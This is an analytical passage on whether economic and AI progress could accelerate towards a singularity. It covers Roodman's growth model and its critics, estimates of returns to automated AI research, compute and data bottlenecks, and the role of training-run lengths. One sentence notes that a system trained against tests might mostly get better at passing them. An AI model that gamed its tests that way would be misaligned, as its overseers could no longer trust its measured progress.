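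Output is even less certain. Roodman estimates it by multiplying population by income per person. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, he assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year. For the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards, he mostly uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, and he fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming income rose and fell with population. As a result, his estimate of income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made the surviving Europeans richer. For most of the series, then, the estimates of output growth are in effect estimates of population growth.

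Roodman takes his error margins from a database built for climate research: 1% either way for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. To see how much these errors matter, he scales the whole series down and then up, changing the oldest figures most. B varies only between 0.49 and 0.62, and the date of the singularity varies only between 2043 and 2050.

This is a useful test of whether the early figures are all too low or all too high. It can't detect errors that vary from century to century, which are the ones that could make a series of jumps look like a smooth curve, or the other way round.

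The record is even less reliable further back. Hanson's estimate for the hunting era depends on Kenneth Weiss's calculation that half a million people were alive at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Roodman noticed that the land area and population density in Weiss's paper multiply to 9.65 million, not half a million. Hanson himself calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias.

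One equation may also not suit the whole million-year record. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because the evolution of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago may have changed how ideas spread. When he includes the earlier figures and starts the model a million years ago, it gives a 98% chance that humanity never takes off. Hanson's model has no break at the arrival of language. In it, growth accelerates smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, when growth from farming had almost reached its full rate.

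### Garfinkel's critique and Roodman's reply

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the case for smooth acceleration and was not convinced. Everyone already knew that growth was faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, he argued, so a curve fitted to both periods is bound to show growth rising with size. The distinctive prediction of the theory of people and ideas is that growth was already rising for thousands of years before industry, and only the earlier data can test it.

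Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate was proportional to the size of the population or economy, which means B = 1. Von Foerster's formula and Kremer's estimates for population both imply almost exactly that. Garfinkel fitted a curve to the McEvedy and Jones population figures from 5000 BC to 1700 AD, leaving out the Industrial Revolution. He also looked at research that uses radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites to trace regional population changes. He rejected B = 1, though he gave his statistical results little weight because the data were so poor.

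The regional evidence, which may matter more, suggests that farming brought a distinct acceleration in each of several regions, at different times. Because the dates differed, the world total would look fairly smooth even if no region had accelerated smoothly.

Garfinkel also doubted that a model with one variable could describe ten thousand years in which institutions, culture and sources of energy all changed. A hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits when something has recently begun to grow much faster, but he suspected that the usual cause is a one-time change of conditions. He didn't particularly favour Hanson's smooth exponentials either, and thought it more likely that growth within each earlier era was irregular, with a rough limit on its speed.

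Roodman replied that the important question was whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1. His own estimate of 0.55 also rejects B = 1, yet the curve still reaches infinity. Garfinkel accepted this criticism as valid. The arithmetic supports Roodman, but it also shows how much any date depends on the exact value of B:

| B | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Years to infinity if the next doubling takes 20 years |
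|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40 |
| 0.55 | 68% | 63 |
| 0.2 | 87% | about 155 |
| 0.05 | 97% | about 590 |
| 0 | 100% | never |

A value of 0.05 would be very hard to tell apart from zero with figures as rough as those for the ancient world.

Roodman also complained that most people in this debate, including Garfinkel, never say how large or how regular a model's errors may be before they count against it. Without such a rule, any model can be said to fit the data, because whatever it misses can be dismissed as noise. His own model has such a rule but fails it, with errors around the Industrial Revolution that are too large and too clustered. He therefore said that growth might well have accelerated in episodes, and that with data this bad, sophisticated mathematics might not add much to ordinary argument. But he knew of no simple theory that produces such episodes.

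### Lists of milestones

Some writers measure the gaps between important events instead of using output figures. An early example in Roodman's survey is François Meyer, who in 1947 picked four dates when he thought human development had surged: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are roughly 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is about 40% as long as the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2190.

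Few people today would put 1100 CE among the four great turning points of history. Without it, the remaining gaps are about 3,950 and 2,300 years, and the milestones converge around the year 4950.

Ray Kurzweil, Theodore Modis, Alexander Panov and Andrey Korotayev have worked with longer lists, some of which begin with the origin of life or earlier. More entries make the result less sensitive to any one of them, but someone still has to decide which events count. People know far more about recent events and can distinguish them more finely. A list might include separate entries for the printing press, the steam engine and the computer, but group a hundred thousand years of improvements in stone tools into one. The gaps between entries would then shrink towards the present even if the pace of change had never altered.

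### The richest economies since 1900

Acceleration in growth is hardest to find in the period with the best data. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. Davidson found no sign of acceleration in the leading economies as a group, and adds that recent figures, if anything, point to a slowdown.

World output can grow faster than this while poorer countries catch up, as Japan did and China has been doing, but catching up ends when they reach the frontier. With population growth slowing as well, a conventional forecast is that world economic growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman's equation is not useful for forecasting income per person. When he fits it to income in France, his stand-in for the leading economies, income in the median simulated history becomes infinite by 6600 BCE.

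Some economists think that growth is slower than exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If productivity grows by 2% this year and keeps rising by the same absolute amount, its growth rate will have fallen to 1% by the time it has doubled. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the ideas equation.) For the distant past, Philippon's model also suggests separate eras, but within each one productivity rises in a straight line rather than exponentially, and the size of the yearly increase changes from one era to the next.

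Roodman replies that a century or two is short compared with the whole record. Earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and he finds it harder to explain steady growth than accelerating growth. In standard models growth is steady because economists assume that technology improves at a constant rate. If output also feeds back into technology and every other input, steady growth is generally unstable. However, the demographic transition is a plausible reason that growth stopped accelerating. If that explanation is right, we can't infer from the steady growth since 1900 how an economy would behave if AI restored the feedback.

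### What can be inferred about the future

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's, asks how much depends on whether past growth is treated as a smooth curve or as separate eras. He thinks the smooth curve is a reasonable but ambiguous fit. If better data ruled it out, he would still expect a forecast based on separate eras to give a good chance of explosive growth this century, though his overall case would be somewhat weaker. He argues that, in either version, constant growth is too recent to justify demanding extraordinary evidence for any forecast that breaks with it.

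Growth rates have risen enormously before, and two centuries of fairly steady growth in the leading economies don't seem enough to show that they can't do so again. Garfinkel agreed that if the growth rate has jumped twice in human history, the chance of at least one more jump is probably above half. But that estimate has no time limit, and the next jump could be a long way off, since the hunting era lasted about two million years.

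Predicting a date from the growth record requires much stronger assumptions. Extrapolating a smooth curve assumes that the feedback that sped up growth in the past still operates, but the growth of population and of the richest economies suggests that it has stopped or weakened. If the record is instead divided into separate eras, the prediction assumes that a third jump would resemble the first two. Ord showed that even a record of continuous acceleration would not imply a singularity.

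The record also does not guarantee that the next large change will be upwards. Roodman ran a version of his model in which production uses up natural resources that renew slowly. Output took off as before, then fell almost to zero when resources ran short. He takes the infinities in his model as a sign that the world economy is less stable, in both directions, than standard theory suggests. He also considers AI the most plausible cause of another take-off, but he bases this on what AI might be able to do, which past output data cannot measure.

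## When AI research speeds itself up

Economists can apply the ideas equation to AI research alone instead of extrapolating from past output. To do this, they compare the effort people have put into AI research with the progress they have made.

Most of this work concerns software, meaning the algorithms, data and code used to build and run AI systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because AI systems are quickly getting better at software research, and because a company can put an improved system to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The question is whether software could keep improving faster and faster on a fixed stock of computers.

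### AI labour in the ideas equation

In the ideas equation,

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

let A now stand for the quality of AI software and L for the amount of research labour. A common measure of A is efficiency. If this year's algorithms need a third of the computing power that last year's needed for the same performance, A has tripled. With human researchers, L grows only as fast as laboratories hire.

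Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research and that C, the computing power available to run them, stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so

L = C·A

The starting workforce of AI researchers could be much larger than the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, within a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

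Putting C·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

and so the growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

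If r is below 1, progress slows, but the total gain can still be large. With λ = 1 and β = 1.25, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the eleventh would take about two years, but the first ten would already have made the software about a thousand times as efficient.

Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while most other writers use it for the ratio λ/β. The two definitions are easy to confuse because progress accelerates when r is above 1 on either one, but their values usually differ. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.25.

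### How researchers estimate r

When human research effort grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β. Dividing by n gives

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of research effort)

If research effort doubled every year while software efficiency doubled every eight months, r would be 1.5. This method needs only the two growth rates, not separate values of λ and β.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this kind of comparison for several areas of AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which assumes that AI already does all AI research. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their range for r as 1 to 4. It also lists an estimate for computer vision from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and one for computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu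 and Anson Ho.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by counting the papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications. They measured progress using existing estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance had fallen. They then used Bayesian statistics, with deliberately vague starting assumptions, to find which values of r fitted both measures. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

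| Estimate by | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

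Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The exceptions are the range for language models and Eth and Davidson's, which starts at exactly 1. Chess has the lowest central value and the best data, because the Elo ratings of chess programs track their progress over time. For each of their three areas, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress and had to assume that progress had been steady. The chess result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the higher figures, though it isn't decisive, because chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

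Counting papers can also mislead. A count of language papers, for example, misses work in computer vision that contributed a lot to "residual connections", an idea many language models use. Counting only the staff and computers of AI companies has a similar flaw, because the companies borrow ideas from universities. Research effort has probably grown more slowly at universities than at the companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth rate of effort and raise the estimate of r.

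The enormous growth in computing power over the same years creates a bias in the other direction. Chan and colleagues point out that some apparent gains from software may have depended on it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining older designs of language models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that changes whose value depends on the model's scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6 for everything else. If computing power had stayed fixed, as it does in the model of an AI workforce, much of the gain might not have appeared.

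### A tenfold pace in about a year and a half

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three areas and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. (Ord's exponent is also 1.39 here, but only because β is close to 1.) The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

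They start the clock at a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone are making training more efficient. If 4.5 months is the doubling time at the first instant, the formula reaches its singularity after

4.5 / (0.39 × ln 2) ≈ 16.6 months

The pace is inversely proportional to the time remaining until the singularity. It reaches twice today's pace after 8.3 months, when half the time has passed, and ten times today's pace after 15 months, when nine tenths has passed. It reaches a hundred times today's pace about five days before the singularity.

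Chan and colleagues calculate that it takes about 17 months to reach the tenfold pace. Their figure differs from the one above mainly because they set the length of the first complete doubling at 4.5 months. In the calculation above, the pace is already rising during that doubling, so it takes only 3.9 months.

Progress reaches ten times today's pace only at the end of the 15 months. The period includes about 8.5 doublings, which would take 38 months at today's pace, so the average pace is about two and a half times today's.

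The timeline starts only when AI systems can do all AI research, so none of this predicts that AI progress will be ten times faster in 2028. According to Chan and colleagues, the result holds if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears. They also note that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve beyond physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

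The calculation could also underestimate the pace of progress. It starts at today's pace, but replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AIs might speed up research at once. Davidson and Houlden's model allows for this initial jump and for a limit on how good software can get.

The value of λ is a further problem. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow of ideas by 2.6, although duplicated work ought to make it less than double. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. Their data are too thin to pin down λ and β separately, and they hope only that the ratio is reasonably accurate. Unfortunately, the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates, while the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference, λ − β. Here is the same calculation with r held at 1.39:

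| λ | β | Months until the pace is tenfold | Months until the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 15 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 21 | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 42 | 47 |

With a more believable λ, reaching a tenfold pace takes between just under two years and three and a half years. This estimate does not account for the other objections.

### Experiments need computers

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea for a better algorithm works. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doesn't double their progress if they have to share the same computers.

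Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Let research depend on both labour L and computing power for experiments K:

research effort = L^(1−ε)·K^ε

In a competitive market, ε should equal the share of a laboratory's research budget that goes to computing. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which puts computing's share at 59%. Counting only research staff and including their equity raises the estimate to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settle on two thirds.

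With K fixed and ε at two thirds, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. The returns to research effort, r, fall to a third of their former value, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Under this assumption, research would accelerate only if the original r were above 3.

Under that formula, enough extra labour can still make up for any shortage of computing power. If labour can't make up for it at all, research can't grow faster than K, and acceleration can't sustain itself, whatever the value of r.

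Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case in between, using a formula that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

research effort = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is −0.2, the L term vanishes as L grows without limit, leaving (½)^(−5)·K, or 32 times K. If both inputs start at 1, unlimited AI labour can therefore speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, which would fit a year's progress into twelve days. Any further speedup would require more computers.

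Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that labour substitutes for computing power quite well if the scale of experiments makes no difference. But if the experiments that matter are those near the scale of the largest current models, the two are strong complements, so extra labour is of little use without extra computers.

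Better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck in that second case. Suppose a laboratory can run fifty experiments a year at close to the size of its largest model. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, its experiments achieve twice as much with the same computing power, but so does the training of its largest model. Because the experiments have to match that model, the laboratory can still run only fifty a year.

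One reasonable reply is that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve those predictions. Another is that AI researchers might design each experiment more carefully or find better algorithms by reasoning alone. Past progress is also some evidence that computing power and researchers can partly replace each other. The ratio between them has changed by orders of magnitude, and if neither could replace the other, a shortage of researchers should have held up progress long ago. This evidence is weaker if progress depends on full-sized experiments, because models have grown along with the computers.

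This seems the most serious objection to a software-only acceleration, since one plausible assumption about experiments lowers r from above 1 to well below 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover. They also suggest testing which algorithms that work in small models also work in large ones. They admit that a full-scale test would need enough computing power to train one of the largest models, which few organisations have.

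### Duplication and data

The exponent λ allows for some duplicated work, but it puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. In the equation, infinitely many researchers make infinite progress instantly. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. The copies would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

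The usual equation was meant for whole economies, in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An AI workforce might grow a hundredfold within months or years, and nobody has tested the equation under anything like those conditions. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the effect of extra researchers depends on how good the software already is, so suddenly adding a huge number of them can't improve it without limit. Ho and Whitfill think this handles the problem better, but it is harder to fit to data.

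AI companies may also run short of data. Models have learned mostly from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly got around this limit by letting models make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. This works because a computer can check the answers quickly.

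AI research is fairly easy to check, since a system can change an algorithm, run it and see whether it trains a model faster. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. Software progress could therefore accelerate where checking is easy and stay much slower elsewhere. Another risk is that a system training against tests would mostly get better at passing them.

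How much data matters for r depends on whether past progress came mostly from better data or from better algorithms. If it came mostly from data, Ho and Whitfill would think an intelligence explosion less likely. AI systems might still help by filtering data, checking it or inventing new practice problems.

### More copies or better researchers

The equation L = C·A treats AI progress as a growing number of researchers. Ord says this describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and leaves out increases in intelligence. He considers it roughly a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that helped more.

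Running more copies of an AI researcher isn't interchangeable with having a better one. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. Tadepalli notes that under the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which he finds implausible.

The estimates of r have the same problem. They mostly measure training efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. Better training efficiency lets a company train a more capable system on the same computers, but it doesn't provide more copies. Chan and colleagues keep L proportional to A only by assuming that twice the training efficiency is worth twice as many researchers, which they call potentially questionable. If better thinking is worth far more than extra copies, this assumption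 makes r too low. But Ho and Whitfill suspect that intelligence itself has grown more slowly than efficiency, in which case using A to measure intelligence would lower r.

Tadepalli divides the problem differently, treating AI research as a large set of tasks. Capability, α, is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and people have to do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. If AI writes a better version of the same program with the same computing power, he counts that as efficiency, although most people would call it capability.

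Even if AI did its share of the tasks instantly and without limit, research in his model could speed up by a factor of at most

1 / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ, which is between 0 and 1, describes how well plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. At σ = 0 it doesn't make up for it at all, and automating nine tenths of the tasks makes research at most ten times faster, as in the earlier example. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370. Automating only half of the tasks allows a speed-up of about six.

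A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI both to become more efficient and to take over new tasks. If AI became more efficient but took over new tasks too slowly, human work would limit the pace. If AI took over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers would have to cover all of them, and total AI labour wouldn't grow. Tadepalli defines one r for efficiency and another for capability, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

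This requires the human share of the work to shrink fast enough, but AI doesn't have to take over every task. That partly answers the objection that some research tasks resist automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, reaches the related conclusion that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research can in principle overcome such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues caution that there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow progress.

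Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast efficiency improves. The most relevant one, based on falling prices for running open models, is that the computing power needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. Together, the estimates imply that efficiency doubles about every 9 months. The number of research staff at the leading laboratories has doubled about every 9.7 months. The r for efficiency is the staff doubling time divided by the efficiency doubling time, which is 1.07.

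Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. He attributes 46% of the recent growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives an r of about 3.5 for capability.

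This figure depends on strong assumptions. It treats every task shorter than the time horizon as automated, although AI fails at half of tasks of that length. The mix of long and short tasks in a test suite may also differ from the mix in a laboratory. The result is also sensitive to σ. If plentiful work on some tasks can't make up at all for scarce work on others, the r for capability drops to about 1.35.

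Tadepalli varied all of his inputs at random within their plausible ranges, 200,000 times:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

The 49% figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, so he stresses that it isn't the probability of an acceleration. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. It has the lower r in 80% of the draws. Progress keeps accelerating in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

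Even when both conditions hold, the acceleration may be too slow to notice. Tadepalli's central value for r is 1.07, and his starting doubling time is 9 months. If λ is 1, the highest value his model allows, each doubling takes about 96% as long as the one before once AI does nearly all the research. Progress would then need about 51 doublings, or some 15 years, to become ten times as fast, and by that time the software would be around two quadrillion times as efficient. It might well reach physical limits first. So a self-sustaining acceleration would produce an intelligence explosion, with years of progress happening in months, only if r were well above 1.

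Tadepalli also leaves out two things that could matter more than his exact figures. His model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments, so the 49% does not reflect that bottleneck. And if an AI system had better judgement than any human about which research to pursue, the model would count that only as an efficiency gain on one task, although choosing the right direction could make all the other work more productive.

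## How long each round of improvement takes

In the timeline calculated from Chan and colleagues' figures, after about 15 months AI software is improving ten times as fast as it does today, and its efficiency doubles every two weeks. But training a leading AI model from scratch takes about three months, so efficiency would double six or seven times between the start of a model's training and the point when it could do any research.

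The equations behind the timeline leave out this delay and assume that any improvement in the software speeds up research at once. Ord argues that the length of the delay, called the generation time, largely determines how explosive the growth can be.

### Growth in rounds

Some feedback is so quick that a continuous equation describes it well. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the noise builds up in steps, but people usually can't hear the separate steps.

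A round of AI improvement can take months or years. Suppose each system builds its successor, and the gain is the square of the current capability:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

Suppose each round of improvement increases capability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five rounds. If each round takes a year, this is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², capability becomes infinite after one year, the time it takes to finish the first round in the version with yearly rounds.

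Finitely many rounds that each add a finite amount can only add up to a finite total. To reach infinity by some date, a system would have to complete infinitely many rounds before it. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that growth has a singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

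He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition. Meeting one by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, even one second, infinitely many rounds take forever. Growth can still be super-exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a finite date. The same is true in a continuous equation with a fixed delay, so the result doesn't depend on progress coming in discrete steps.

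The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough for their total length to be finite. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how quickly, starting from Solomonoff's halving argument. Suppose the first round takes two years. If the machines in round n are n² times as fast as the first ones, the rounds take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of 3.3 years. If the machines are only n times as fast, the rounds take 24 months, 12 months, 8 months and so on. The first thousand rounds take 15 years, and the total grows without limit. Moravec found that the border between a finite and an infinite total is only slightly above n, at n·log(n)·log(log(n))·…, with ever more logarithms.

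### Why a shrinking doubling time proves little

Forecasters usually track doubling times, which mix the length of a round with the size of its gain. For one round,

doubling time = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

A one-second round that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it.

Suppose every round takes a year, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The four years then contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. This resembles the halving argument, but each group of doublings still takes a full year, so the doubling times don't add up to a finite total, even though they shrink towards zero.

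Ord also imagines a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. By that formula, it rises more than a thousandfold in the first year but never reaches a singularity.

Recent growth therefore can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about later rounds. Near the border between growth that leads to a singularity and growth that doesn't, tiny differences change the outcome, and measurements of AI progress are too rough to detect them. Even if a singularity is certain, its date may be hard to predict, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) find in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* when they make the timing of improvements random.

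### What a minimum length does

Suppose the first round takes 12 months, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and every round doubles capability. Without a minimum, all the rounds together take

12 + 10.8 + 9.72 + … = 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 months

and capability reaches infinity after ten years.

Now suppose no round can take less than three months. Rounds shorten to about that length after seven and a half years, when 13 rounds have raised capability to about 8,000 times its starting level. From then on there are four rounds a year, so capability grows 16-fold a year, which is very fast but is ordinary exponential growth. After ten years, capability is about 8 million times its starting level.

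Ord thinks it highly unlikely that AI could bring real generation times arbitrarily close to zero. How low they could go depends on what the AI is improving.

### Loops from seconds to decades

| What AI improves | Approximate length of a round today | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions | Seconds or more | Faster models and automatic tests |
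| Post-training, the further training that follows pretraining | Perhaps weeks, judging by release dates | Faster models and quicker ways to check answers |
| Pretraining, the long initial training run | Three to four months for the run alone | More chips or more efficient algorithms |
| Chips and the factories that make them | Years | Automated design and faster construction |
| The technology for printing chips | Decades | Faster experiments and machine-building |

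Scaffolding changes take effect without retraining. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, it also updated the scaffolding of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the update and the new model together completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. But Ord thinks a model that kept redesigning its own scaffolding would probably soon run out of useful changes, because the model itself would stay the same.

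Post-training times are harder to find. AI Central's *Convergent Evolution* lists three versions of Google's Gemini Flash model released about three weeks apart, on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. These gaps are only an indirect clue to how long post-training takes, because a company can develop several versions at once, and an earlier version may not have helped build the next. Bigger improvements are less frequent. Tomasz Tunguz, an investor, finds that since November 2025 the median gap between large jumps in the best score on one widely used index has been about three and a half months, with no rise in the rate of releases.

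Faster computers would shorten much of post-training, but a system that learns from week-long experiments would still have to wait a week for each result. Good training data may also take longer to produce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI surpasses people, it will have to make better data than people can supply, and that this would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

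The best figures are for pretraining. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists the training times of many models. The six that used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations each took between 89 and 104 days. They include GPT-4 (2023), which took 95 days, and Grok 3 (2025), which took 90 days despite using about 17 times as much computation. For GPT-6 Astra, a press report, Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), gives 90 to 120 days on 100,000 chips. Astra is also an example of the feedback loop, since InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model in whose training earlier models played a substantial role.

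There is no sign yet that rounds of improvement are getting shorter, and over a longer period they have lengthened. Training GPT-3 took about 15 days in 2020, and Epoch AI finds that training times for leading language models have multiplied by about 1.4 each year since then. Each round also includes the time researchers spend finding improvements before the training run.

Companies have mostly used their extra chips to train larger models rather than to finish training sooner. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4 needed around 25,000 chips, and that a run 100 times as large would use 800,000 newer chips for months. Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects a future training run to use 400,000 chips. If the work divided perfectly, 400,000 chips of the same kind could repeat Astra's training in less than a month.

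Hardware loops are much slower. Chan and colleagues expect better chips to take years of manufacturing and construction. Ord estimates that a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. AI might do the design work much faster, but people or robots would still have to build and test the machines. Even if AI cut a twenty-year loop to two years, that loop would still be much slower than pretraining is now.

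Each of these loops will probably fail to meet one of Ord's two conditions. Scaffolding rounds are short, but their gains run out. New training methods and better chips can add much more, but they take time, and AI can probably shorten that time only so far.

### Whether training runs could keep shrinking

If a training algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this tradeoff to estimate how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress.

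The central estimate is that, ignoring retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the company uses one of the doublings to halve the length of its training runs. The acceleration then takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the acceleration more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. In the timeline based on Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency. Adding one more doubling for retraining delays the singularity from about 17 months to about 23.

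This calculation has training runs getting shorter all along as progress speeds up. If AI took over research suddenly, while a run still took 100 days, the delay would be much longer. Forethought simulates this case, beginning with software efficiency that doubles every two to six weeks:

| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | Months to infinity without retraining | With a first run of 30 days | With a first run of 100 days |
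|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

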